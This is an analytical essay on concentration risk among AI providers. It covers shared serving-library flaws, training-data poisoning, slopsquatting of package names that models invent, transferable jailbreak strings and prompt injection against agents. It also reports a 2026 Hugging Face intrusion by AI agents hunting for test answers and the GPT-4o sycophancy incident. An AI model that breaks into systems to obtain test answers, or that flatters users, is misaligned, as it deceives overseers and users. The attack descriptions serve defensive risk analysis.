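The Herfindahl–Hirschman index from the previous section has a direct meaning in this model. Let provider *i* have a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of the clients, and let *p* be each provider's chance of compromise. Choose a client at random and suppose that it has been hit through its provider. The chance that this provider is *i* equals *s*<sub>i</sub>, because every provider is equally likely to be compromised. All of provider *i*'s clients are then hit, and each of the remaining clients still has a chance *p* of being hit through another provider. Averaging over the providers gives the expected share of clients hit:

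Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> [*s*<sub>i</sub> + *p*(1 − *s*<sub>i</sub>)] = *H* + *p*(1 − *H*),

where *H* is the HHI. With *p* at 2 per cent, the result is 11.8 per cent for ten equal providers and 100 per cent for one. For the market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, whose HHI is 0.30, it is 31.4 per cent.

This is also the chance that any other given client is affected at the same time. A hospital whose model has failed might try to send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but in the four-provider market there is an almost one-in-three chance that the neighbour's model has failed too.

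The formula should use the HHI for the layer of the supply chain that the attacker compromises, calculated from each provider's share of clients. Judging by downloads, that HHI is about 0.05 for an attacker who poisons one developer's models on Hugging Face, but it must be far higher for one who breaks into Hugging Face itself.

### When harm grows faster than the number of victims

Twenty clients harmed every year may be easier to cope with than 1,000 harmed once in fifty years. One way to represent this is to let the harm grow with the square of the share hit, so that an attack on twice as many clients does four times the damage. The expected harm is then

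*p* × [*H* + *p*(1 − *H*)],

which is the chance that a client is hit multiplied by the expected share hit along with it. For ten equal providers this is 0.02 × 0.118 = 0.00236. With a single provider, the share hit is either nothing or everything, so the expected harm is just that provider's chance of compromise. To do equally well, the single provider would need a chance of 0.236 per cent a year, which makes it about 8.5 times safer than each of the ten.

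How much safer a single provider must be depends on the realistic alternative. If the market could support just three suppliers, as Bradner thought was true of operating systems, a single provider would have to be only about 2.9 times safer than each of them.

Squaring is an assumption, and it fits some kinds of harm better than others. When a service fails, clients that would normally help each other or switch to a competitor may struggle to do so because everyone else needs the same help. Other harms shrink per victim as the number of victims grows. One investigation and one fix can serve every victim, and a thief who steals the keys of thousands of companies may not have time to use most of the keys.

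Some rough evidence comes from ordinary security incidents. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, cite data from the companies RiskRecon and Cyentia, in which the median loss was $77,200 for an incident at one organisation and $999,500, about 13 times as much, for an incident that spread to others. Incidents that spread reached eight other organisations for each one where they began, so roughly nine were affected in all. Losses therefore grew faster than the number of victims, but if they had grown with the square of that number, they would have been 81 times as large. The threshold for the most expensive 5 per cent of incidents was 26 times as high for those that spread as for those that did not ($417 million against $16 million).

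If loss grows as a power of the number of victims, these ratios suggest a power of about 1.2 to 1.5. A single provider would then need to be only about 1.4 to 2.8 times safer than each of ten providers. The estimate is crude, partly because incidents that spread tend to begin at large firms, which have more to lose anyway. Still, it suggests that the factor of 8.5 may exaggerate how much worse a concentrated market is.

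### Attackers who can use only part of what they reach

In the model so far, a compromise harms every client. If it harms only a fixed share of each provider's clients, every average is multiplied by that share, and the comparison between one provider and ten stays the same.

Concentration can reduce the harm if attackers can exploit only a limited number of victims. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders had access to far more networks than they chose to exploit by hand. Suppose that an attacker can exploit at most 50 clients after any one compromise. A single provider with a 2 per cent annual chance of compromise then leads to an average of one victim a year. Ten providers with the same chance each lead to an average of ten victims a year in total, because compromises are ten times as frequent and each can still produce 50 victims.

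This limit matters for espionage that needs patient human work. It hardly matters for an outage, a poisoned model or malware that steals keys automatically, which don't need the attacker's attention for each victim. AI could also raise the limit where it does apply. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's report *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Marsh McLennan analyst Matthew Berninger gives the example of an attacker who could once carry out 10 attacks a week and can now carry out 100.

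### A bigger prize and a bigger defence

All the calculations above use the same chance of compromise for every provider, whatever its size. In practice, a large provider is a more valuable target, which raises its chance of compromise, but it also has more money to defend itself, which lowers that chance.

Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) uses the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of using a popular product. Attackers prefer common products, and a worm spreads faster when most machines it reaches are vulnerable. Each new customer accepts this penalty in return for compatibility with everyone else, but also slightly raises it for all existing customers without bearing the harm to them. People may therefore adopt popular products more readily than is good for the group.

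In a formal model by O'Donnell, which Geer and his co-authors summarised in 2020, attackers choosing between two equally vulnerable operating systems ignore the smaller one until its market share is large enough to justify the effort. Under the model, they had no reason to write malware for the Mac until it had at least a sixth of the market. By the same reasoning, clients of a small provider would have some protection because attackers would prefer larger targets. But attackers have to choose between targets only while each attack takes much effort. In the campaign that reached LiteLLM in March 2026, stolen publishing tokens also let the attackers compromise Telnyx's package with little additional work. As automation reduces the effort an attack takes, small providers can expect less protection from their size.

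Geer, Jardine and Leverett also tried to calculate when a small organisation should hand its security to a large one. In their example, the small organisation stops 75 per cent of attacks and the large one 99.9 per cent. If the small organisation would face one attack, it gains by moving as long as the large one faces no more than 287, because 0.999<sup>287</sup> is about 0.75. If it would face two, the limit is 575.

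The percentages are invented, and the method treats every attack as independent. Real attempts are often copies of one another, so a provider that blocks the first will probably block the rest. The paper mentions that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million suspicious emails a day. If these were independent attempts, a defence that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would allow 36,000 break-ins a day. Even so, the example shows that a provider can be much better at stopping each attack and still be compromised more often.

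The safety gain from a larger budget is just as uncertain. Suppose one provider has the combined security budget of ten small ones, and the chance of compromise falls in proportion to spending. Its chance drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which is just low enough to make its expected harm smaller than that of the ten providers, even with squared harm. But if all the attackers who had divided their efforts among the ten now target the one, and its chance of compromise rises in proportion to their effort, that chance returns to 2 per cent.

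#### Evidence on which effect is stronger

No study has measured these two effects for AI platforms, and the evidence from other software is mixed.

Large organisations appear slower to fix known flaws. In Kenna Security and Cyentia data on 300 companies, which Geer and colleagues used in 2020, companies with more than 5,000 employees took 47 days longer than those with 500 or fewer to patch half of the flaws that nobody had yet exploited. However, these figures include all kinds of company computers, and a provider may patch the servers its clients depend on much sooner than its office machines. Geer and colleagues also cite research on the financial sector finding that smaller firms suffered larger direct losses from security incidents than bigger ones, possibly because smaller firms invest less in security.

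Large scale also helps providers detect or withstand some attacks. An antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner, and a large network can absorb a flood of traffic that would overwhelm a small one. OpenAI or Google can probably spot an attempt to exhaust a model's capacity more easily than a start-up with one rack of GPUs.

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to give all its desktop computers nearly the same software. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that considered the plan. Participants distinguished configuration attacks, which exploit mistakes in how a system is set up, from technology attacks, which exploit flaws in the software itself. A single standard set-up helps against configuration attacks because experts can check it carefully, but it makes technology attacks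 worse because every machine has the same flaws.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead, but warned that attackers would switch to technology attacks. It therefore also recommended automatic diversity, such as arranging each computer's memory differently so that an exploit written for one doesn't work on the next. Some attacks that would have stolen data then only cause a crash. The workshop's two organisers, Birman and Schneider, concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads". The workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was, so the advice relied on a belief that configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time.

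Configuration mistakes matter on AI platforms too. Wiz gained deep access to Hugging Face in 2024 partly because containers could reach an identity service that should have been closed to them, and LiteLLM's second breach began with a key that nobody had revoked. A client that leaves a large provider and runs a model itself bears the risk of such mistakes alone.

Market structure also influences how much providers spend on security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modelled firms that run financial infrastructure and face an attacker. Competing providers charged less and invested less in security than a monopoly, and could be more vulnerable. Clients still preferred several providers to one. The monopoly invested too little in a small market and too much in a large one. The model is idealised, but its results suggest that more competition does not automatically improve security.

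According to Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), much of the original argument rested on Microsoft's culture of insecurity, and few people had expected the company to start taking security seriously. When it did, its dominance spread the improvement to most of the world's computers. A dominant AI provider could spread good or bad practice just as widely.

The premise that large providers are not safe enough to offset the risk from their size is plausible but unproven. The safety advantage they need ranges from none, for someone who cares only about the average number of victims, to a factor of 8.5, for someone who fears the worst year and could otherwise have ten independent providers. Nobody has shown that the largest AI providers have an advantage close to 8.5.

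### Whether clients can leave in time

During an outage, clients know immediately that something is wrong and may be able to switch providers. They can stop using a poisoned model only after somebody notices the poisoning. Switching can't protect them from a data theft, because the attacker already has the data by the time they hear of it.

Concentration makes switching harder because the remaining providers must absorb more work when one fails. If a provider with a share *s* of all requests fails, the others need *s*/(1 − *s*) more capacity to take over its work. When one of ten equal providers fails, the other nine must each handle about 11 per cent more requests, which they might manage. When a provider with 40 per cent fails, the rest need 67 per cent more capacity. If one of two equal providers fails, the other has to double its capacity at once, and service may suffer for its existing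 clients as well as the new ones.

The attack on Dyn in 2016 is a useful comparison because Dyn, like a model API, was a running service. It helped users' computers find the addresses of websites, and a flood of traffic against it disrupted some 69 internet companies, including Netflix and Spotify. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue that if each company had run this service itself, an attack on one wouldn't have affected the others. That is true of a single attack, but each company would have had less capacity than Dyn to withstand a flood, and an attacker with the same resources could have struck several of them in turn.

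### What insurers assume

Insurers have a financial reason to assess the effect of concentration accurately, because one incident that harms thousands of their customers could produce thousands of claims. They use the term "single point of failure" for a shared technology whose failure could disrupt many companies.

In 2025 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter asked CyberCube and Cyence, two leading firms that model cyber disasters, whether AI had become a separate source of them. CAS reports that both said it had not, because they thought AI was not yet widespread enough or important enough to companies' revenue. They expected it instead to make existing kinds of attack more frequent and more severe.

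CyberCube's view has since shifted. In the first half of 2026, it asked modellers to prepare for AI becoming core infrastructure, which could make suppliers of computing power, clouds and models shared points of failure (*AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*). *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a later report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, treats this as a present danger. According to the report, a handful of models already support thousands of organisations. Its scenarios include an outage at Anthropic, a flawed version of a widely used model and a poisoned source of common data.

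CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so it benefits when they see new risks to model. Its change of view also reflects real growth in AI use, but the scenarios are assumptions about what could happen and can't show how often it will. Laux and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the data. An insurer that scans a company from outside can learn that it uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but can't easily tell what for. Questionnaire answers may soon be out of date. Without current information on how companies use the model, an insurer may know a provider's share of clients but has to guess the pass-through.

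### Two attacks in 2026

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face partly supports the argument. Its potential reach was enormous, but almost nothing is known to have passed through to clients, probably because the AI agents behind it were looking only for test answers. The platform's size helped attract them, because so many people keep datasets there that the agents had reason to expect the answers might be there too.

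Clients had no chance to avoid the intrusion because Hugging Face told the public about it three days after the intruders' last recorded action. If the intruders had wanted private models, most clients would have learned of the theft after it was over.

LiteLLM was a small company whose software Wiz found in 36 per cent of cloud environments. A regulator looking for dangerous concentration by revenue or headcount would probably have overlooked it. It was more vulnerable than a large provider with the same number of clients, because it attracted attackers but had fewer resources for defence. The two compromises in 2026 suggest that a 2 per cent annual chance of compromise would have been much too low an estimate for this supplier, though one bad year is little evidence.

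Far fewer clients suffered than the 36 per cent might suggest, for two main reasons. Many had pinned an older version, which limited the damage much as differences between Windows computers had limited the Storm worm. PyPI also quarantined the malicious versions within three hours in both attacks. Concentration helped here because nearly everyone gets Python packages from PyPI, so a single quarantine each time stopped further downloads for all of them. If ten separate registries had carried the package, each would have had to discover and remove the malware.

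## Weaknesses that different providers share

The comparison between one provider and ten assumed that a compromise at one of the ten does not make a compromise at the others more likely. That assumption fails when several providers have the same flaw. If ten companies run the same faulty library, an intruder who can exploit it may get into all of them, and clients cannot see this risk from the companies' market shares.

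### One cause for several failures

Suppose that two providers each have a 2 per cent chance of compromise in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's failures come from a common cause that always hits both. That cause strikes with a chance of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and each provider keeps a chance of about 0.018 of failing on its own. The chance that both fail is then roughly

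0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023,

or 0.23 per cent, which is almost six times as high. A third provider would hardly help. Three independent providers would all fail in the same year 0.0008 per cent of the time, but the common cause would still bring down all three 0.2 per cent of the time.

The table applies the same reasoning to the earlier market of 1,000 clients, with a common cause that affects every provider. The figure of a tenth is illustrative, like the 2 per cent.

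| | Ten independent providers | Ten providers, a tenth of failures in common | One provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clients harmed per year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 44 | 61 | 140 |
| Chance that at least half of the clients are harmed in one year | Less than one in a million | 0.2% | 2% |
| Expected share of clients hit, given that one particular client is hit | 11.8% | 20.5% | 100% |

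Shared weaknesses therefore make a market of ten providers behave more like a market of one, which weakens the case for splitting up a dominant provider. If harm grows with the square of the share of the market hit, a single provider must be 4.9 times safer than each of ten providers to match their expected harm, compared with 8.5 times if the ten shared no weaknesses.

Providers can acquire a common weakness through several things they share.

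| What providers share | How one fault reaches several of them | What limits the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Several providers collect the same poisoned web pages | Each filters its data differently, and later training may disable a backdoor |
| Models adapted or distilled from one another | A backdoor passes from the original to its descendants | Many backdoors pass on weakly or not at all |
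| Serving libraries | The same flaw lets an intruder into each provider's servers | The attacker still has to reach each server, and set-ups differ |
| Clouds | One operator's failure or stolen credentials affect several tenants | Separate data centres and separate credentials |

Training data is unusual because the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, someone who publishes them on the open web may poison the models of every provider that collects them, with no more effort than poisoning one. The evidence is much more concrete for serving libraries, where researchers have found the same flaw in several competing products.

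### A flaw copied between serving libraries

In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a library that programs use to send each other messages. It used a ZeroMQ Python function that unpacks each message with Pickle, a format that can run code when a program opens it. The connection didn't authenticate senders, so anyone who could reach it could take over the machine.

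The researchers then found nearly the same code in the serving programs vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The affected file in SGLang opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News (2025) reported that November that all four flaws came from Meta's, but the published evidence of copying is firm only for SGLang and Modular. Nvidia's developers may have made the same mistake independently, since the unsafe function is the most convenient one.

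| Software | Date of the fix | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced Pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a keyed hash, so that the server rejects messages from strangers |
| Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced Pickle with another data format |
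| SGLang | None complete by Oligo's report | Made partial fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None by Oligo's report | Left the flaw in place |

The number of clients this put at risk is hard to estimate. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. But much other software uses ZeroMQ, and an open connection is dangerous only if the program behind it unpacks messages unsafely. SGLang's own list of adopters, which Oligo reproduces, includes xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A company on the list doesn't necessarily run its main service on SGLang or leave the connection open.

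Keeping these ZeroMQ connections on an internal network protects a provider from strangers on the internet, but not necessarily from its own tenants. Wiz's researchers reached internal services from their own container at both Hugging Face and Replicate, and an attacker in that position could also look for a ZeroMQ connection.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that publicises software flaws, described three more Pickle flaws in SGLang in March 2026. Its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published in May, describes three flaws, two of them of the same type, although one of those two involves dill, a close relative of Pickle. In July, its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another. Most of these six flaws affect only servers with a particular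 optional feature switched on, which considerably reduces the number of exposed installations.

#### The same mistake without the same code

Serving programs can share a weakness because they do the same job, even if none copied another's code. Many models come with a chat template, a short text that tells the server how to format a conversation. Templates can contain instructions, and if a server executes them without restriction, whoever wrote the model file can run code on that server. The Hacker News (2026) reports this type of flaw in the serving program SGLang, after developers had already fixed it in two others, llama_cpp_python and vLLM. An attacker could in principle use one malicious model on a hub to attack users of several serving programs, though the conditions for an attack differ by program. In SGLang, for example, the flaw affected only a feature that ranks documents.

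Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for failures that appear only when many clients use a server at once. Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks. Their tool varied the timing and mixture of valid requests to vLLM and SGLang, and found 15 potential flaws, of which developers confirmed 10. (The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13.)

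Each type of failure turned up in both programs. Some flaws let stored data from one request contaminate the answer to another, so a victim received a wrong value taken from somebody else's prompt. Others slowed or crashed the server. In vLLM, one valid but unusual kind of request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, and then stopped their answers altogether. An attacker would still need a different method for each program, because similar failures came from different flaws. The common cause is the pressure on every provider to share memory and computing time among clients.

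Attackers can use a published fix in one project to find the same flaw in another. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied 688 AI infrastructure projects and 251 published flaws, and found that the same patterns recur across projects that do similar work. They built a tool that takes a known flaw and looks for variants in other projects. It found more than 20 new flaws in 20 projects, and the developers had acknowledged 11 of these flaws.

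*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed 529 published flaws in LLM software and classed only 28 of them, about 5 per cent, as unsafe unpacking of model files. Most of the 529 were traditional software flaws not specific to language models.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A client may use a second provider's model to check the first one's answers. This works well if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

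| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Two accurate models also agreed more often than two inaccurate ones, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

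The agreement is real, but part of it may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Good models also fail mainly on hard questions, where they may all choose the same plausible wrong answer. An error in the answer key would also increase agreement, since every model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong in the same way.

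*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share errors. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Weaker models must have lowered the majority's score somewhat. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions.

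If an attacker poisons the weights of one provider's model, a rival's model has no reason to produce the same bad answer. Asking a second model is therefore a better defence against this kind of tampering than against ordinary mistakes, which both models may make. It fails if the poisoning came through data that both providers collected, and it gives little protection when an attacker exploits a mistake that both models already make.

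### Package names that several models invent

Programmers often ask a model for code and then install the software packages it mentions. Some of those packages don't exist, because the model made up a plausible name. An attacker can register that name on a package registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), upload malware under it, and wait for someone to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the name for this attack, slopsquatting, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attacker doesn't have to break into the model provider or the registry, and registering a name is free.

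Spracklen and colleagues first measured at scale how often models invent package names, using 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2 per cent of the package references from commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those from open models were to packages that did not exist. Of the distinct invented names, 81 per cent were each produced by only one model.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Each model invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages it mentioned, and DeepSeek's open model was no worse than the rest. Together the models invented 2,282 package names, including 104 that all five produced.

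The 104 shared names make up under 5 per cent of the invented package names, but models repeated them so often that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42 per cent. An attacker who compares several models can therefore concentrate on a short list that reaches the customers of four providers. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160. He suggests that the names recur because the models learned from the same tutorials and documentation, which often call a package by something other than its registered name.

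Not every shared name is available to an attacker. More than half are one character away from a real package, and registries block some lookalikes. Four of the 16 JavaScript names belong to a group that only one organisation can add to. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier, longer list, its security staff replied that their rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration.

Few people seem to have registered these names so far. Churilov's earlier list was public by mistake for six months, which let him compare names that anyone could have found with names he had never published. About 1 per cent of each group had been registered by November 2026. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication. A new registration also isn't necessarily hostile, because researchers reserve names to keep them from attackers. At least one of the 25 newly registered names carried malware.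 The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

The rates may not apply to the strongest systems in use. Two of the five models tested were small and cheap, and OpenAI's model ran with minimal reasoning and refused almost a third of the prompts. An agent that looks up a package before installing it would catch an unregistered name, but not one that an attacker had already registered. In a small test of models that run on a user's own computer, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

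### Attacks that carry over to other models

Models from different providers can also be vulnerable to the same adversarial text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made openly available models ignore their safety training, then found that some of the same strings worked on commercial models whose weights they could not see. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open model and use it against a commercial one.

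Those results are weak evidence of whether the same strings would work today, because providers have since trained models to resist such strings and added filters to block them. A string tuned to one model's weights also tends to depend on details that other models don't share, such as how the model divides text into tokens. Attacks written in ordinary language are more likely to work across models, because they rely on the ability to follow instructions, which all the models need.

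An attack can also transfer only partly from one model to another. The long answers that ExtendAttack causes delayed other users much less on one tested model than on the other two. An attack that loses most of its effect on a different model may still be worthwhile to an attacker, particularly if trying it takes almost no resources.

For clients, the most important shared weakness is that agents can be misled by hostile text in a place many of them read, such as a popular web page or a software package's documentation. If the text misleads agents built on several providers' models, switching between those providers does not protect a client from the attack.

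### What the theory of monoculture proves

The theory of algorithmic monoculture studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that firms that all adopt the same hiring algorithm can end up with worse employees overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each firm used before. Their result concerns ordinary operation and doesn't depend on a sudden failure.

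As a simplified example, suppose that a screening tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of strong applicants, while the recruiters at two firms each wrongly reject 20 per cent, independently of each other. If both firms use the tool, 10 per cent of strong applicants get no interview at either firm. If both rely on their recruiters, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent get none. Each firm makes fewer mistakes with the tool, but together they lose more strong applicants. The actual proof deals with firms that rank applicants and hire in turn, and it shows only that this loss can happen.

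In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues studied the same problem from the applicant's side, asking how often every system rejects the same person. They examined the hypothesis that systems built from shared components fail the same people more often. Unlike Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, this hypothesis has to be tested with data.

Kim and colleagues tested both ideas with real CVs and 20 language models. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. With 20 different models, the figure was about 20 per cent, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

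Uniformity had mixed effects in the simulation. Firms made their best hires when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. When all firms used the same model, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose between them.

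Results like these apply only partly to deliberate attacks, because average correlations can understate the danger. In the hiring models, mistakes happen by chance, and the damage depends on how often they coincide. An attacker looks for mistakes that coincide. Two models might share one mistake in a hundred, which would hardly affect a hiring market, but an attacker needs only that one. In Churilov's study, two models' invented package names overlapped by about 22 per cent on average, but the names that matter most to an attacker are the few that all the models share.

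These results can also overstate how much risk providers share. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password gets into one company, however similar its model's answers are to those of its rivals. Agreement on examination questions does not show whether two providers have the same passwords, staff or network rules. Part of the loss in the hiring theory also comes from firms competing for the same few people, and a hospital and an insurer that both receive bad answers are not competing in this way. But the theory's warning still applies, since each client may sensibly choose the best model for itself and still leave the whole group more exposed.

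### Whether one fix serves everyone

A component that everyone uses also gets more attention from security researchers, and when they find a flaw, one repair can protect everybody. Triton, Nvidia's widely used program for running models, is an example. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of three flaws, found by Wiz in 2025, that began with a small leak of information and ended with control of the server. Wiz told Nvidia in May, and TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* gives version 25.07 as the first safe release. Every operator could get the repair from the same place, although each still had to install it.

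Copied code has the drawbacks of a shared component, but fixing one copy does not fix the others. Meta fixed the flaw in Llama Stack in October 2024, but vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, which had the same flaw, were not fixed until seven months later. During that time, anyone could read about the flaw in Llama Stack and look for it in other projects.

Even within a single project, developers may fix one instance of a mistake and leave others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-537* (2026) lists one of the Pickle flaws made public in March as fixed in SGLang 0.5.10. The July flaw was in a different part of the program and had no patch when CERT announced it. SGLang's developers had begun moving to a safer message format by then, but operators had to switch Pickle off themselves.

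A shared library doesn't automatically reduce the time that clients spend exposed. If every library has one serious flaw a year and repairs take a month, each of ten providers is exposed for one month a year, whether they share a library or each use their own. With a shared library, however, all ten are exposed in the same month, and an attacker needs to develop only one method instead of ten. The shared library is safer only if the extra attention it receives makes flaws rarer or repairs faster by enough to outweigh these disadvantages. This seems likely for a well-funded product such as Triton, but much less likely for a project whose maintainers did not respond when CERT tried to coordinate a repair, as CERT reported in both May and July.

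Known flaws are easy to look for. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a free scanner with more than 1,400 rules for recognising flaws in over 75 AI components. An operator can use it to check its servers without waiting for each supplier's notice, but attackers can also run it against any server they can reach.

Mistakes that models have learned are harder to repair at the source, because each provider has to retrain its own model. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing, which each provider would also have to adopt separately. The registry is a better place to deal with invented names, because when PyPI blocks one, nobody can register it, and users of every model that suggests it are protected.

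## Detection, switching and supervision of critical providers

Substitutability is how quickly and fully a client can replace one provider with another. A client can leave a provider before the harm reaches it only if it notices the problem and has an alternative ready. Clients often struggle with both, which is the main argument for regulators to supervise providers that many clients depend on.

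### Faulty models that stayed in service

A model or its serving software can change for the worse while still returning answers, which is harder to notice than an outage. Too few attacks are known to show how long such a change can last, but two accidents in 2025 give some idea.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers.

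| Fault | Began | Ended | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting produced stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to three models |
| The sampling code sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | Confirmed for one model, suspected for two others |

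Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also caused different symptoms on different machines, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Willison (2025) notes that the company had recently reported another serving fault, which affected two of its larger models for 56.5 hours.

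The first fault is the most useful guide to deliberate tampering. It affected fewer than one request in a hundred for more than three weeks, and became much more noticeable only after a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers. An attacker who spoiled a similar share of answers might also go unnoticed for weeks. A small share of requests can still involve many people. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The third fault was in the sampling code, where Yao and colleagues placed their attack.

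The faults had little effect on clients who reached the same models through another company's cloud. The first fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. A client could therefore have avoided the faults almost entirely by changing hosts and keeping the same model. Changing hosts would not have helped if someone had poisoned the model's weights, because every host would have received the same weights.

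OpenAI detected and began reversing a bad update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

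Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were positive. One of the changes had added users' votes on answers to the training, and OpenAI thinks this made the model more agreeable. Hillel and colleagues deliberately exploited the same kind of feedback.

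At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change in the tone of so many conversations is easy to spot, but an update that altered only answers about one company or one drug would have been harder to notice.

### Tests for a model that has changed

Clients can also test a model regularly instead of waiting for complaints. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These values vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. For *n* tokens with averages *a*<sub>i</sub> in the first period and *b*<sub>i</sub> in the second, the difference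 is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>|.

To check whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the results between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. One unrelated letter is enough because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it had difficulty detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly testing would cost about 14 cents a year.

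The researchers then monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) at ten providers for more than four months. They used a stricter rule that ignored small shifts, and still found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI, and 34 involved open-weight models, which clients might expect to stay the same. They asked four providers about some of the changes. Two never replied and two declined to give details, so none of those changes has been confirmed.

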